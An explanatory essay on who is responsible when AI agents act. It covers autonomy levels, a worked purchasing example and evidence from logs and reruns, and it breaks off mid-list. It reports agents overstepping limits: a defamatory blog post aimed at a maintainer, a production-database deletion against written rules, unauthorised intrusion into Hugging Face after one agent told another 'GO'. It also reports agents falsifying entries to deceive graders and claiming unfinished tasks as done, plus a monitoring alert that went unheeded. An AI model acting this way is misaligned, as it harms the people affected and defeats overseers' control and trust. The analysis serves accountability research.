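# Who Is Responsible When a Machine Acts: Autonomous and Human-Directed Decisions

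## What does it mean for a machine to act on its own?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a code editor. While an ordinary chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent asked to plan a trip can search for flights, compare them, fill in the forms and pay, and the person who asked may see nothing until the tickets arrive. Companies and private users now use agents for programming, customer service, research and purchasing. When an agent's work causes harm, people ask whether someone told it to do what it did or whether it acted on its own.

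Three groups of people usually influence what an AI agent does. Developers build the agent and train the model inside it. Deployers, often employers, put it to work and give it access to accounts and data. Users give it a particular task. Because any of them may have determined part of what the agent did, whether it acted on its own has to be judged one step at a time. A step is a single act or decision within the task, such as choosing a supplier or deleting a file. It is a human-directed action if a person specified or approved its content, and an autonomous action otherwise, even though people set up the agent. Calling an action autonomous implies nothing about free will or about the disputed question of whether machines make choices at all.

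### Five things a person can set

Suppose an office manager asks her company's automated purchasing agent to restock the printer paper for under $500. She has set a goal and a price limit but left the means open, since she didn't name a seller or quantity. The company's IT department set the agent's access, meaning the accounts, credentials and tools it can use. Someone also decided which steps, if any, need a person's approval before they take effect.

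Goal, means, limits, access and approval can vary separately. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. An agent that can only read a database has a smaller action-space than one that can also write to it. Autonomy is the room the agent has to work out how to reach a goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. An agent following a long written procedure has little room to decide at each stage, whatever its permissions.

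An agent can be highly autonomous and still be able to do almost nothing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching, but whose only tool is a calculator. Another agent might have a full set of tools but less autonomy, because it stops to ask its user before using any of them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents on autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can change in its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people), the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and how many kinds of task they can handle. A financial program that recommends trades and one that executes them may contain the same model but differ enormously in efficacy. The word "autonomous" therefore conveys very little about a system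 unless the speaker specifies in what respect and to what degree. Where harm has occurred, the system's access largely determines how much damage a step could do, while the instructions and approvals determine whether a person chose that step.

### From operator to observer

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to run without the user's involvement, and they measure it by the role left to the user. To show the difference, they vary only that role and keep the same model, tools, and request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

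At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when she clicks a button and completes her lines of code. At level 2 she is a collaborator who divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its part at any moment. At level 3 she is a consultant. She may no longer be able to take over, but she comments on the plan and answers questions about which literature to pursue. At level 4 she is an approver, and hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs her consent for an action. At level 5 she is an observer who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

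The user's move from consultant at level 3 to approver at level 4 is a small step, but it matters a good deal for responsibility. Before writing the final report, a level 3 agent might ask the user what format she wants. A level 4 agent selects a format and asks her to confirm it. She has a say in both cases, but at level 4 the format did not come from her. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4, because a user who has stopped paying attention may approve things she never considered.

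They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, and a weak one can run unattended on simple work. If they are right, a high level of autonomy always results from someone deciding, or neglecting to decide, which steps no person will see, and never from improvements in a company's models alone.

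Products on the market rarely operate at just one level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents, using public documents. Within a single chat product, it rated ordinary conversation at level 1 and a "deep research" mode at levels 3 to 5. Agents that automate office work operate at level 1 or 2 while people configure them, but a new email or a database change can later trigger them to run at levels 3 to 5 with nobody present.

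Users also change how much autonomy a machine has. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default requires users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions, so more of the agent's steps went ahead without a person's prior approval. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step beforehand to watching the agent and intervening. That is plausible, though the data don't measure how closely anyone was watching.

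Whether any agent is fully autonomous depends on the scale used to measure autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of competing criteria, reports that no fully autonomous agents are yet in use, while Staufer and colleagues put several products at level 5. The two claims are compatible. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve their top grade for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control. Level 5 in Feng and colleagues' scheme requires only that the user take no part in the work while it runs, and a modest office workflow can meet that requirement.

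### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works without a person's involvement, and European legislators use the word the same way. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy", which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain as some degree of independence from human involvement. Under these guidelines, a system that cannot start until a person types in its inputs still qualifies, as long as no person controlled or exactly specified the output. Staufer and colleagues specify that by autonomy they mean automation without a human in the loop, not "independent volition".

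Philosophers also use "autonomy" in a sense that comes from Immanuel Kant, who in 1785 defined it as the will's property of "being a law to itself", as translated in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that an autonomous will is free from outside causes and also acts on principles that it lays down for itself, which have authority over it because it made them. The entry compares a person with a state. A colony lacks autonomy because another people's will made its laws, and it would lack autonomy even if its governor never interfered.

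Later philosophers extended the idea from moral law to how people run their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) surveys accounts on which autonomous people can reason and control themselves, and act on desires and values that are in some sense their own, often because they have reflected on them and endorse them. Critics reply that manipulation can shape the endorsement as easily as the desire, so each endorsement seems to need another to support it. Despite these disputes, on some of these views autonomy is still part of what makes a person morally and legally responsible.

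Engineers call a machine autonomous when it runs unattended, while philosophers call a being autonomous when it governs itself. People who confuse these meanings can argue that the agent was autonomous, that autonomous beings are responsible for what they do, and that the agent is therefore responsible and the people around it are not. The first premise is true only in the engineers' sense, and the second is plausible only in the philosophers'. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) describes how the word encourages this mistake. Once people call an entity autonomous, they also expect it to act morally and be accountable, which is a reason to speak of a machine's "independence" instead. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, likewise finds that the two meanings are similar on the surface but deeply different, since one is a condition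 of moral agency and the other describes what a system can do.

A machine's lack of a will of its own also does not mean that somebody told it to do what it did. Training can leave a model with a learned disposition, a tendency to behave in some way that nobody wrote as a rule, and an action that arises from it may have no human author. The European Commission's guidelines describe something close to this: "implicit" objectives, which nobody stated and which people can only deduce from a system's behaviour.

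One objection is that the two meanings are ends of a single scale. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "weak" autonomy for finding the means to goals that others set and "strong" autonomy for setting one's own goals and values, with a continuous range between them. This scale may help engineers who try to build strong autonomy, but the argument about the purchasing agent still fails, because hours of unsupervised work are evidence only of weak autonomy. Gransche (2024), in *Normgiving Technology?*, sees no point in declaring one use of the word correct, since someone could always cite an older use to "correct" it. He asks only that people keep the meanings apart when they draw conclusions from them.

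### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" also has several meanings. Causal responsibility means having helped to bring about an outcome, and even a storm can have it. Moral responsibility means being an appropriate target of praise or blame, which requires more than a causal part in the outcome. Battaglia, following the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, also ties responsible control over a machine to knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Civil liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who did nothing blameworthy. Criminal liability means being subject to punishment by the state, and for most crimes it requires a mental element, meaning intention, knowledge or recklessness.

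One person may bear some of these and not others. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, where blame seems called for but no person or machine can fairly bear it.

### The purchasing agent in ten steps

In the example of the office manager and her paper, the company has a standing contract with a stationery supplier that fixes prices for the year and carries a $2,000 fee for early cancellation. The IT department, acting for the company as deployer, gave the agent a login at that supplier, a browser and a company card. It also wrote a short purchasing procedure and one approval rule, which requires the user's consent before any payment above $300. The agent then does the following.

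| Step | What the agent does | Who set the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes on the task of restocking paper for under $500 | User, who typed the request |
| 2 | Checks the stockroom count | Deployer, whose procedure starts with a stock check |
| 3 | Fixes the quantity at 80 reams | Deployer, whose procedure gives the level to refill to |
| 4 | Gets a price of $480 from the contract supplier | Deployer, whose procedure puts that supplier first |
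| 5 | Looks up prices at three other sellers | Developer, who wrote price comparison into the product |
| 6 | Selects a seller asking $390 | Nobody |
| 7 | Opens a customer account with that seller | Nobody |
| 8 | Pays $390 with the company card | User, who approved the payment on screen |
| 9 | Cancels the standing contract | Nobody |
| 10 | Sends a report with the price and delivery date | Developer, who wrote the report template |

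The company has saved $90 on paper and owes $2,000. Seven of the ten steps were human-directed, but the cancellation that led to the $2,000 charge was not. The cancellation didn't require approval because the approval rule covered payments, and this was a click on a web page that was invoiced later. The manager did approve step 8, but her screen showed the purchase and not the cancellation. The report template had no line for contracts, so she first learned of the cancellation from the invoice.

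Nobody set step 9, in the sense that no person specified or approved it, but the deployer, the user and the developer all have some causal responsibility for the fee. The deployer supplied a login that could cancel contracts as well as place orders. The user set a limit that, on a natural reading, covered the whole cost of the job and not just the price of the paper. The developer trained a model that tended to cancel an arrangement it had just replaced. Their moral responsibility depends on what each knew or should have checked. An IT department that had read the contract and still issued an unrestricted login is more to blame than a manager who had never heard of the contract. Civil liability determines who finally pays, and criminal liability is unlikely because nobody intended the loss or knowingly risked it.

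Some of the entries are open to argument. A workable test is that a person sets a step when an instruction or approval picks out that act, or a kind of act to which it plainly belongs. If setting a goal counted as specifying every means to it, the manager would have specified all ten steps, including the cancellation, and no agent with a task could ever take an autonomous action. If only exact commands counted, she would have specified almost nothing. Steps 6 and 7 are close calls. The manager arguably adopted the choice of seller in step 6 when she approved the payment, and step 7 is close because buying from a new seller often requires an account. Step 9 has no similar connection to an instruction or approval. If the IT department had also required consent for changes to supplier contracts, the agent would have stopped and asked the manager. If she had then clicked yes without reading,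 the same cancellation at the same cost would have been a human-directed action.

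## How can anyone tell whether a person set a given step?

The table could name who set each step in the purchasing example because the example specified every instruction, login and click. After a real incident, investigators have to work these out from records, which are usually held by different parties. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that leaks private information while handling a customer complaint. The user asked for a draft reply. The deployer had connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer had configured it to send messages without confirmation. Someone who read only the user's request could not tell how the leak happened.

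### What the records can show

An instruction log holds the text that reached the agent, including the standing instructions from developer and deployer, the user's request, and anything the agent read while working. It is the best evidence that a person specified a step, because an investigator can search it for words that describe the step. But the text alone doesn't prove who wrote it or whether the writer had the right to instruct the agent. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts, file storage and a place in a group chat, then had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks, some with hostile aims. Agents carried out requests from people who were not their owners, and some accepted an impostor as the owner. Those steps were human-directed, since a person asked for them, but that person was a stranger to whoever had set up the agent. In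 several cases, agents also reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not.

Instructions can also misdescribe the agent's situation. In one set of test prompts, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left the test machines online and that three models got into the real systems of three organisations. The incidents began in April 2026, and Anthropic found them in late July. An investigator who had only the prompts would have concluded that the models couldn't reach any outside systems.

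Permission records, such as lists of accounts, credentials and network settings, would have corrected that mistake. They show what an agent could do and who made it possible, but they can't show that anyone wanted it done, as with the purchasing agent's login.

Approval records show who consented to an action and when. They are much more useful if they also preserve what was on the screen, but even then they don't show how carefully the person read it. If a user has turned on automatic approval, the record contains one human decision, to stop checking, followed by a long series of steps that nobody reviewed beforehand.

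Training records can explain a tendency that a model learned and connect it to the developer, but they rarely connect the developer to a particular step. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a review of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. During that run, the model searched increasingly often for hidden files and for the code that would grade it, and training reinforced the habit. OpenAI concludes only that this "may have contributed" to what the model did later, and training records usually can't support a much stronger conclusion.

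The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than any of these. When asked why it did something, a language model produces a plausible account from the text available to it, and that account may not match what caused the action. Reasoning the model wrote before acting is better evidence because it could not have been written to fit the outcome, but it may still leave out factors that influenced the action.

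### Changing the instruction

An investigator can use a counterfactual test to check whether an instruction produced a step. They change the instruction, keep everything else the same, and run the agent again. If the step disappears, it depended on the instruction.

Language models complicate the test because the same input can lead to different steps on different runs. One rerun therefore proves little, and the investigator has to compare rates. Suppose the purchasing agent cancels the supplier contract in 30 of 100 runs with the manager's original request, and in 3 of 100 runs after someone deletes the $500 limit. If *p* is the first rate and *q* the second, the share of the original cancellations that depended on the limit is (*p* − *q*)/*p*, here 27/30 or 90%. The formula assumes that deleting the limit never causes a cancellation that would not otherwise have occurred. It also describes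 the runs as a group, so for the one run that cost the company $2,000, it gives only the probability that the cancellation depended on the limit.

Rare steps are even harder to test by rerunning the agent. An agent that does something destructive once in a thousand runs has about a 90% chance of not doing it in 100 reruns. Even 300 reruns without the destructive step are compatible with a true rate of around 1%, which is high for a product with millions of users.

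A positive result also doesn't mean that a person set the step. The manager's price limit may have caused most of the cancellations without specifying any of them. The test only identifies causes, so an investigator still has to read the instruction to decide whether it specifies the act. A negative result can be more informative. If the agent cancels contracts equally often however the user phrases her request, the cancellations more likely come from the deployer's configuration or the model's training. The investigator must still check whether either of two instructions would have been enough on its own. If the IT department and the manager had both ordered the cancellation, deleting either order would change nothing.

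Reruns are most reliable when the task was short and the agent's environment is easy to restore. If an agent has worked for days, read websites that have since changed, and exchanged messages with other agents, it may be impossible to recreate the situation in which it acted.

### Who set what in four incidents

The entries under "Means" concern the step that did the harm, and some of them rest on one party's account.

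| Incident | Goal | Means | Limits | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Scott Shambaugh, February 2026 | Operator: contribute code to open-source scientific software | Nobody, by the operator's account | Operator, who set few | Operator, who gave the agent its own accounts |
| PocketOS deletion, April 2026 | PocketOS: a routine job in a test environment | Nobody | PocketOS, in written rules that the agent broke | PocketOS and its cloud provider, through an overly broad credential |
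| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | Attackers: steal information from chosen organisations | Attackers for the main stages, the model for most of the detail | Attackers, who kept a few approvals | Attackers, who supplied the tools |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI: solve a set of security exercises | Nobody | OpenAI, in instructions and technical barriers that did not hold | OpenAI for part; the agents obtained the rest without permission |

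### When the task was harmless

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the AI agent behind the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the post an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

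Nobody knew at first who ran the agent, so outsiders had only its public activity to go on. Shambaugh found that the account had been active day and night for about 59 hours, and that the attack post appeared about eight hours in. It is very unlikely that one person sat typing throughout, but a person could have stepped in for ten minutes to order the post.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he said he was running a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source projects without help. He says he neither commissioned the post nor read it before it went up, and he apologised. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running a personal AI agent, on an isolated machine with its own accounts. In a post reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh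 adds that the operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator did not explain why he left the agent running for six days after the attack.

The operator did publish the file that defined the agent's personality, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. He also said that when the agent told him about comments on its work, he usually told it to respond by itself. These instructions make his part in the attack larger than "I didn't write it" suggests. Still, an instruction not to back down plainly covers arguing back under the rejected proposal, but only a strained reading would extend it to a public attack on a named volunteer. If his account is true, the post was an autonomous action. Running the agent with and without those lines of the personality file could show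 how much they contributed, but this would require knowing which model was active at the time. Only the operator might know that, and he is anonymous and has good reason to play down his role.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) also used timing as evidence, on a much larger scale. It studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and became famous for posts in which agents founded religions or declared hostility to humanity. Li wanted to find out how many of these posts were the agents' own work. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a regular schedule, so an agent left alone posts at fairly even intervals, and a person who prompts it makes them less even. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. It is zero for an agent that posts exactly every four hours and rises as the gaps become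 more uneven.

The study covered 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments from 22,020 agents. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. Three began with accounts that had the irregular timing typical of human prompting, one was mixed, and two came from accounts with too few posts to classify. Li also checked the method using a 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that returned early, 87.7% were ones the method had marked as human-influenced.

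This is good evidence that people were involved in the most famous posts. It is weaker evidence about any single post, because uneven timing shows that a person was around but not what they asked for. Regular timing doesn't rule out human influence either. If an owner writes "start a religion" into an agent's personality file and then leaves it alone, the agent will post regularly on a subject that a human chose.

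The main facts are less uncertain for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, because its founder, Crane, published them himself. His *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database his customers' businesses depended on. According to Brinsa, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the software used for testing, when it hit a problem with a credential. It found a different credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database and its backups. The deletion took about nine seconds.

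PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. In a "confession" afterwards, the agent listed the principles it had violated. The list helps locate the rules, which anyone can check against the log, but it is almost useless for explaining why the agent ignored them. Judging by the instruction log alone, this is a clear case of a machine doing something people had told it not to do.

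The people around the agent look worse once its permissions are considered. According to a summary on bubbles.town, someone had created the credential for adding and removing web domains, but it could also delete live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane emphasized the role of the surrounding systems more than the model's. Railway, the cloud provider, let a single command erase a volume and its backups without confirmation, while encouraging customers to use AI coding agents.

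Brinsa concludes that the agent "never exceeded the access it had been handed." The credential did technically allow the deletion, but it is less certain that anyone had granted the agent that access, since the company had left the credential in a file for another purpose and the agent went and found it. Similarly, an employee can open a colleague's drawer with a key from another room without having permission to do so. Either way, nobody set the deletion step, and the written rules make that easier to establish here than in most incidents.

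A much smaller incident followed the same pattern, though no written rule was involved. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, discusses a report in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It couldn't undo the removal. The user set the goal but never approved the steps the assistant took to meet it.

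### When the task was an attack

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code for espionage against roughly thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It judged the attackers to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. These people chose the targets and approved moves from one stage to the next, including the decision about which data to take.

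The attackers asked for break-ins at particular organisations and got them. Most of the technical steps they never saw plainly belonged to the kind of act they had ordered, just as an order to paint a house covers the individual brushstrokes. Anthropic's estimate of 80% to 90% measures how much of the labour the machine did. It doesn't show that the campaign was that autonomous in the sense that matters for responsibility, because a person can set an action in one sentence and leave the machine hours of work.

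In July 2026, OpenAI's staff also asked AI agents to attack test targets. The staff were running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents had no permission to use the internet or communicate with one another, but over several days many did both, and hundreds took part in breaking into Hugging Face.

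Most of what outsiders know about the instructions comes from two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices. They found that the instructions allowed agents to exploit only one specified weakness in each exercise and warned that any other approach would fail. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and around 700 of them joined the attack.

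Many of the agents were working on exercises that had no solution. OpenAI found that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. The agents already had a way to get the answers by cheating, but they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the grader would also check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about that grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores, and it did not help them carry out their instructions either.

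In some transcripts, one agent appears to give another an order. One agent wrote that its task covered the test target and not Hugging Face's real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued, noting that "GO authorization" had arrived. Someone reading the log would need to see who sent each instruction, as well as its text, to know that no person had given this one. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents on some tasks, and suspects that this training led to the unauthorised cooperation.

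People did make decisions that let the attack happen. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity on June 27, eleven days before the events that led to the break-in began. Staff traced the activity to agents in the same kind of test, and those on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI later paused such tests after an outage and restarted them on July 7. These decisions about limits and access bear on blame, but none was an instruction to attack Hugging Face or any other real company.

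OpenAI also ran something close to a counterfactual test. It measured how often a model compromised the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. The exercises stayed the same, so the assigned goal alone doesn't explain the behaviour, and OpenAI's choice of setup also affected it. However, the comparison changed the instructions and the software together, so it can't separate their effects. The outside investigators also couldn't repeat it on the main model, because OpenAI told them that the model was no longer available even to its own researchers.

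The agents' behaviour also varied without anyone changing the instructions. Of 533 agents active on the message board while the attack sped up, over 90% quickly joined in, but some refused. One described the intrusion as "clearly unethical" and left it alone. An investigator who reran only a few agents could have concluded that the setup was safe.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts to see whether they could deceive the grader. The falsified entries they found were small and obvious, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, which was far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, to do most of the reading. Some of the model's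 errors went unnoticed for a while, and the investigators say they might not have noticed if it had lied.

### Did the "rogue" agents do as they were told?

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, believes that records like these show that agents were following instructions in many cases. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, someone asked Ferguson about OpenAI's admission to Australia that one of its agents had hacked a government website. According to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026), he said that he would resist the idea that agents "break loose" or have desires of their own. He said that in many of these cases, companies had announced that a system had escaped their control, and the audit trails later revealed that "they were instructed to go do things and they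 did it." He compared an agent to a hammer and said that the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

Part of Ferguson's argument fits the Hugging Face case well. OpenAI's staff told the agents to exploit software and removed safeguards that its customers' versions have. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) reported that one agent, once outside the test, went to infrastructure connected with the project behind the benchmark it was trying to solve. The agent seems to have still been working on its assignment, and the published transcripts can be explained without assuming it had a will of its own. Ferguson is also right that "it broke loose" is a convenient claim for a company to make.

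OpenAI's account differs on the step itself, describing the incident as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed." The company has an obvious interest in saying so, since an order from its staff to attack another company would be far worse than a containment failure. The outside investigation is an imperfect check on this claim. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between July 7 and 13. The investigators' report gives a formal start date of June 26 but confirms that virtually all their data came from July 7 or later. OpenAI also supplied the records and could redact non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out.

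A human order to attack Hugging Face could be missing from this material, but it would have to be absent from some 1,300 transcripts in which agents discussed their instructions at length and repeatedly described the attack as outside their task. An agent with such an order would have had no reason to question whether its task covered Hugging Face, or to treat another agent's "GO" as permission. On this evidence, Ferguson is right about the goal but wrong about the break-in. People told the agents to solve security exercises by a method that ruled out the break-in.

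His hammer comparison fails at the same point, because a hammer doesn't select the nail. The 2025 espionage campaign fits his description much better, because the attackers wanted the break-ins they got. PocketOS is nearly the opposite case, since the instruction log contains a prohibition. Ferguson said only that his claim held in "a lot of these circumstances", and he didn't identify a particular audit trail in the remarks that Bolt quotes. The claim may therefore be accurate for incidents whose records he has seen and the public has not. Bolt thinks the Hugging Face affair was mainly a failure by the people responsible for monitoring the agents. That can be true even though nobody ordered the attack, but whether it makes anyone liable is a separate question.

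Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, expects Ferguson's position to push companies to keep tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. Such logs would have settled much of the argument about Shambaugh's attacker. They would have helped less in the Hugging Face case, where the instructions are fairly clear but it is still unclear why so many agents disregarded them. Finding out would require training records, and the outside investigators had agreed with OpenAI not to review the effects of training. The FTC has since opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which reportedly covers safety controls on agents and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments.

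## Do current machines follow rules or make choices?

People who disagree about whether machines merely follow rules often mean different things by "following a rule." For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face ignored an instruction to exploit only one specified weakness in each exercise, even though the computers running them carried out every calculation exactly as the software required.

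### Three kinds of rule-following

In the simplest case, a person writes each condition into the code and the computer checks it. The purchasing agent's approval rule could work this way, with the software stopping to wait for a click if a payment is above $300. The software compares two numbers, and nothing the agent has read can change the result. When a coded rule leads to harm, an investigator can find the line that caused it and usually the person who wrote it.

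A language model also runs on code that people wrote, but that code contains almost nothing about purchasing or contracts. It specifies a fixed series of mathematical operations that turn the text so far into a score for each possible next token. The numbers used in these operations, called weights, are set during training, when an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts them to bring the model's output closer to a target. The model can't deviate from its weights, because the computer applies them without exception. A learned disposition, such as a tendency to cancel an old contract after finding a cheaper seller, is spread across a huge number of these weights, and no person chose any of them.

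A rule stated in words, such as "never delete anything without asking", reaches the model as part of its input. The rule changes the scores, often by a lot, but the model has no separate mechanism that checks each action against it and blocks violations. The PocketOS agent could therefore break its written safety rules while its code and weights worked normally. A company that wants a guarantee has to enforce the rule with code outside the model.

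Long before computers, philosophers drew a related distinction between conforming to a rule and following one. Behaviour conforms to a rule if it fits the rule, but to follow a rule, on this view, someone has to grasp it and act because of it. Kant wrote in 1785 that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its idea of a law. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without having any idea of it. Kant made a similar point about a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper's conduct conforms to duty, but duty is not his reason for it.

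Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) shows how hard it can be to tell following a rule from making a choice. A pupil who has learned to add two writes the series correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists he is going on in the same way. What he wrote up to 1,000 fits both "add two" and "add two up to 1,000 and four after that". Any record of past behaviour fits indefinitely many rules. Readers dispute what Wittgenstein's own solution was, but many find it in shared practice, in which people train one another and treat some continuations as mistakes.

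The same problem affects anyone who tests an AI agent. An agent that has asked for consent before each of its last 1,000 deletions may have learned to ask before deleting any file, or only before deleting the kinds of files that appeared in those 1,000 cases. The record fits both, and the difference shows only when the agent has to delete an unfamiliar kind of file. Users correct agents all the time, so the appeal to shared practice doesn't clearly exclude machines. But people also adjust a faulty thermostat without thinking it understands that it was wrong, so correction leaves open Kant's question about grasping the rule.

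The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) distinguished "rules of conduct" from "laws of behaviour". Rules of conduct are precepts a person can be aware of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as that a man squeaks if pinched. Turing was answering an argument that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He agreed that no set of rules of conduct is complete, since a traffic light might break and show red and green together. But it doesn't follow that there are no complete laws of human behaviour, and he knew of no way to show that there are none.

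In Turing's terms, a model's weights are closer to laws of behaviour, and its written instructions are rules of conduct. Human bodies presumably obey laws of behaviour too, so a model could always apply its weights and still make choices.

### From scores to a word

Suppose an agent is handling an invoice, and the model gives the next word a score of 2 for "approve", 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "ask". A real model scores many thousands of tokens, but three are enough to show how it works. A standard formula, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities:

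probability of a word = *e*^(score/*T*) ÷ the sum of *e*^(score/*T*) over all the words

Here *e* is about 2.718 and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours high scores. At a temperature of 1, the three words get values of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so "approve" has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67.

| Word | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
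|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| refuse | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| ask | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The software then samples, picking a word at random according to these probabilities. It adds the word to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) lists several variations, including greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word. With greedy decoding, this agent would write "approve" every time.

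People set much of this process. They wrote the formula, selected the temperature, decided to sample, chose the training data and wrote the instructions that came before the invoice. Nobody wrote the scores of 2, 1 and 0, or decided that this invoice should have a 67% chance of approval. An engineer who knows nothing about invoices can halve the rate of refusals by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5. But the engineer can't use the temperature to make refusal more likely than approval, because the scores determine that order.

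The same arithmetic shows how a model can break a rule stated in words. Suppose the deployer adds an instruction to refuse all invoices from this seller, and the scores change to 0 for "approve", 4 for "refuse" and 1 for "ask". At a temperature of 1, the agent refuses about 94% of the time but still approves about 17 invoices in every thousand. Greedy decoding would eliminate those 17 approvals. But it would still approve an unusually worded invoice if the instruction had less effect on the scores and "approve" remained the highest.

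### Christian List's three conditions

It may seem that a calculation followed by a random draw leaves no room for choice. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that this looks for choice at the wrong level. Building on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he proposes that anything has free will if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
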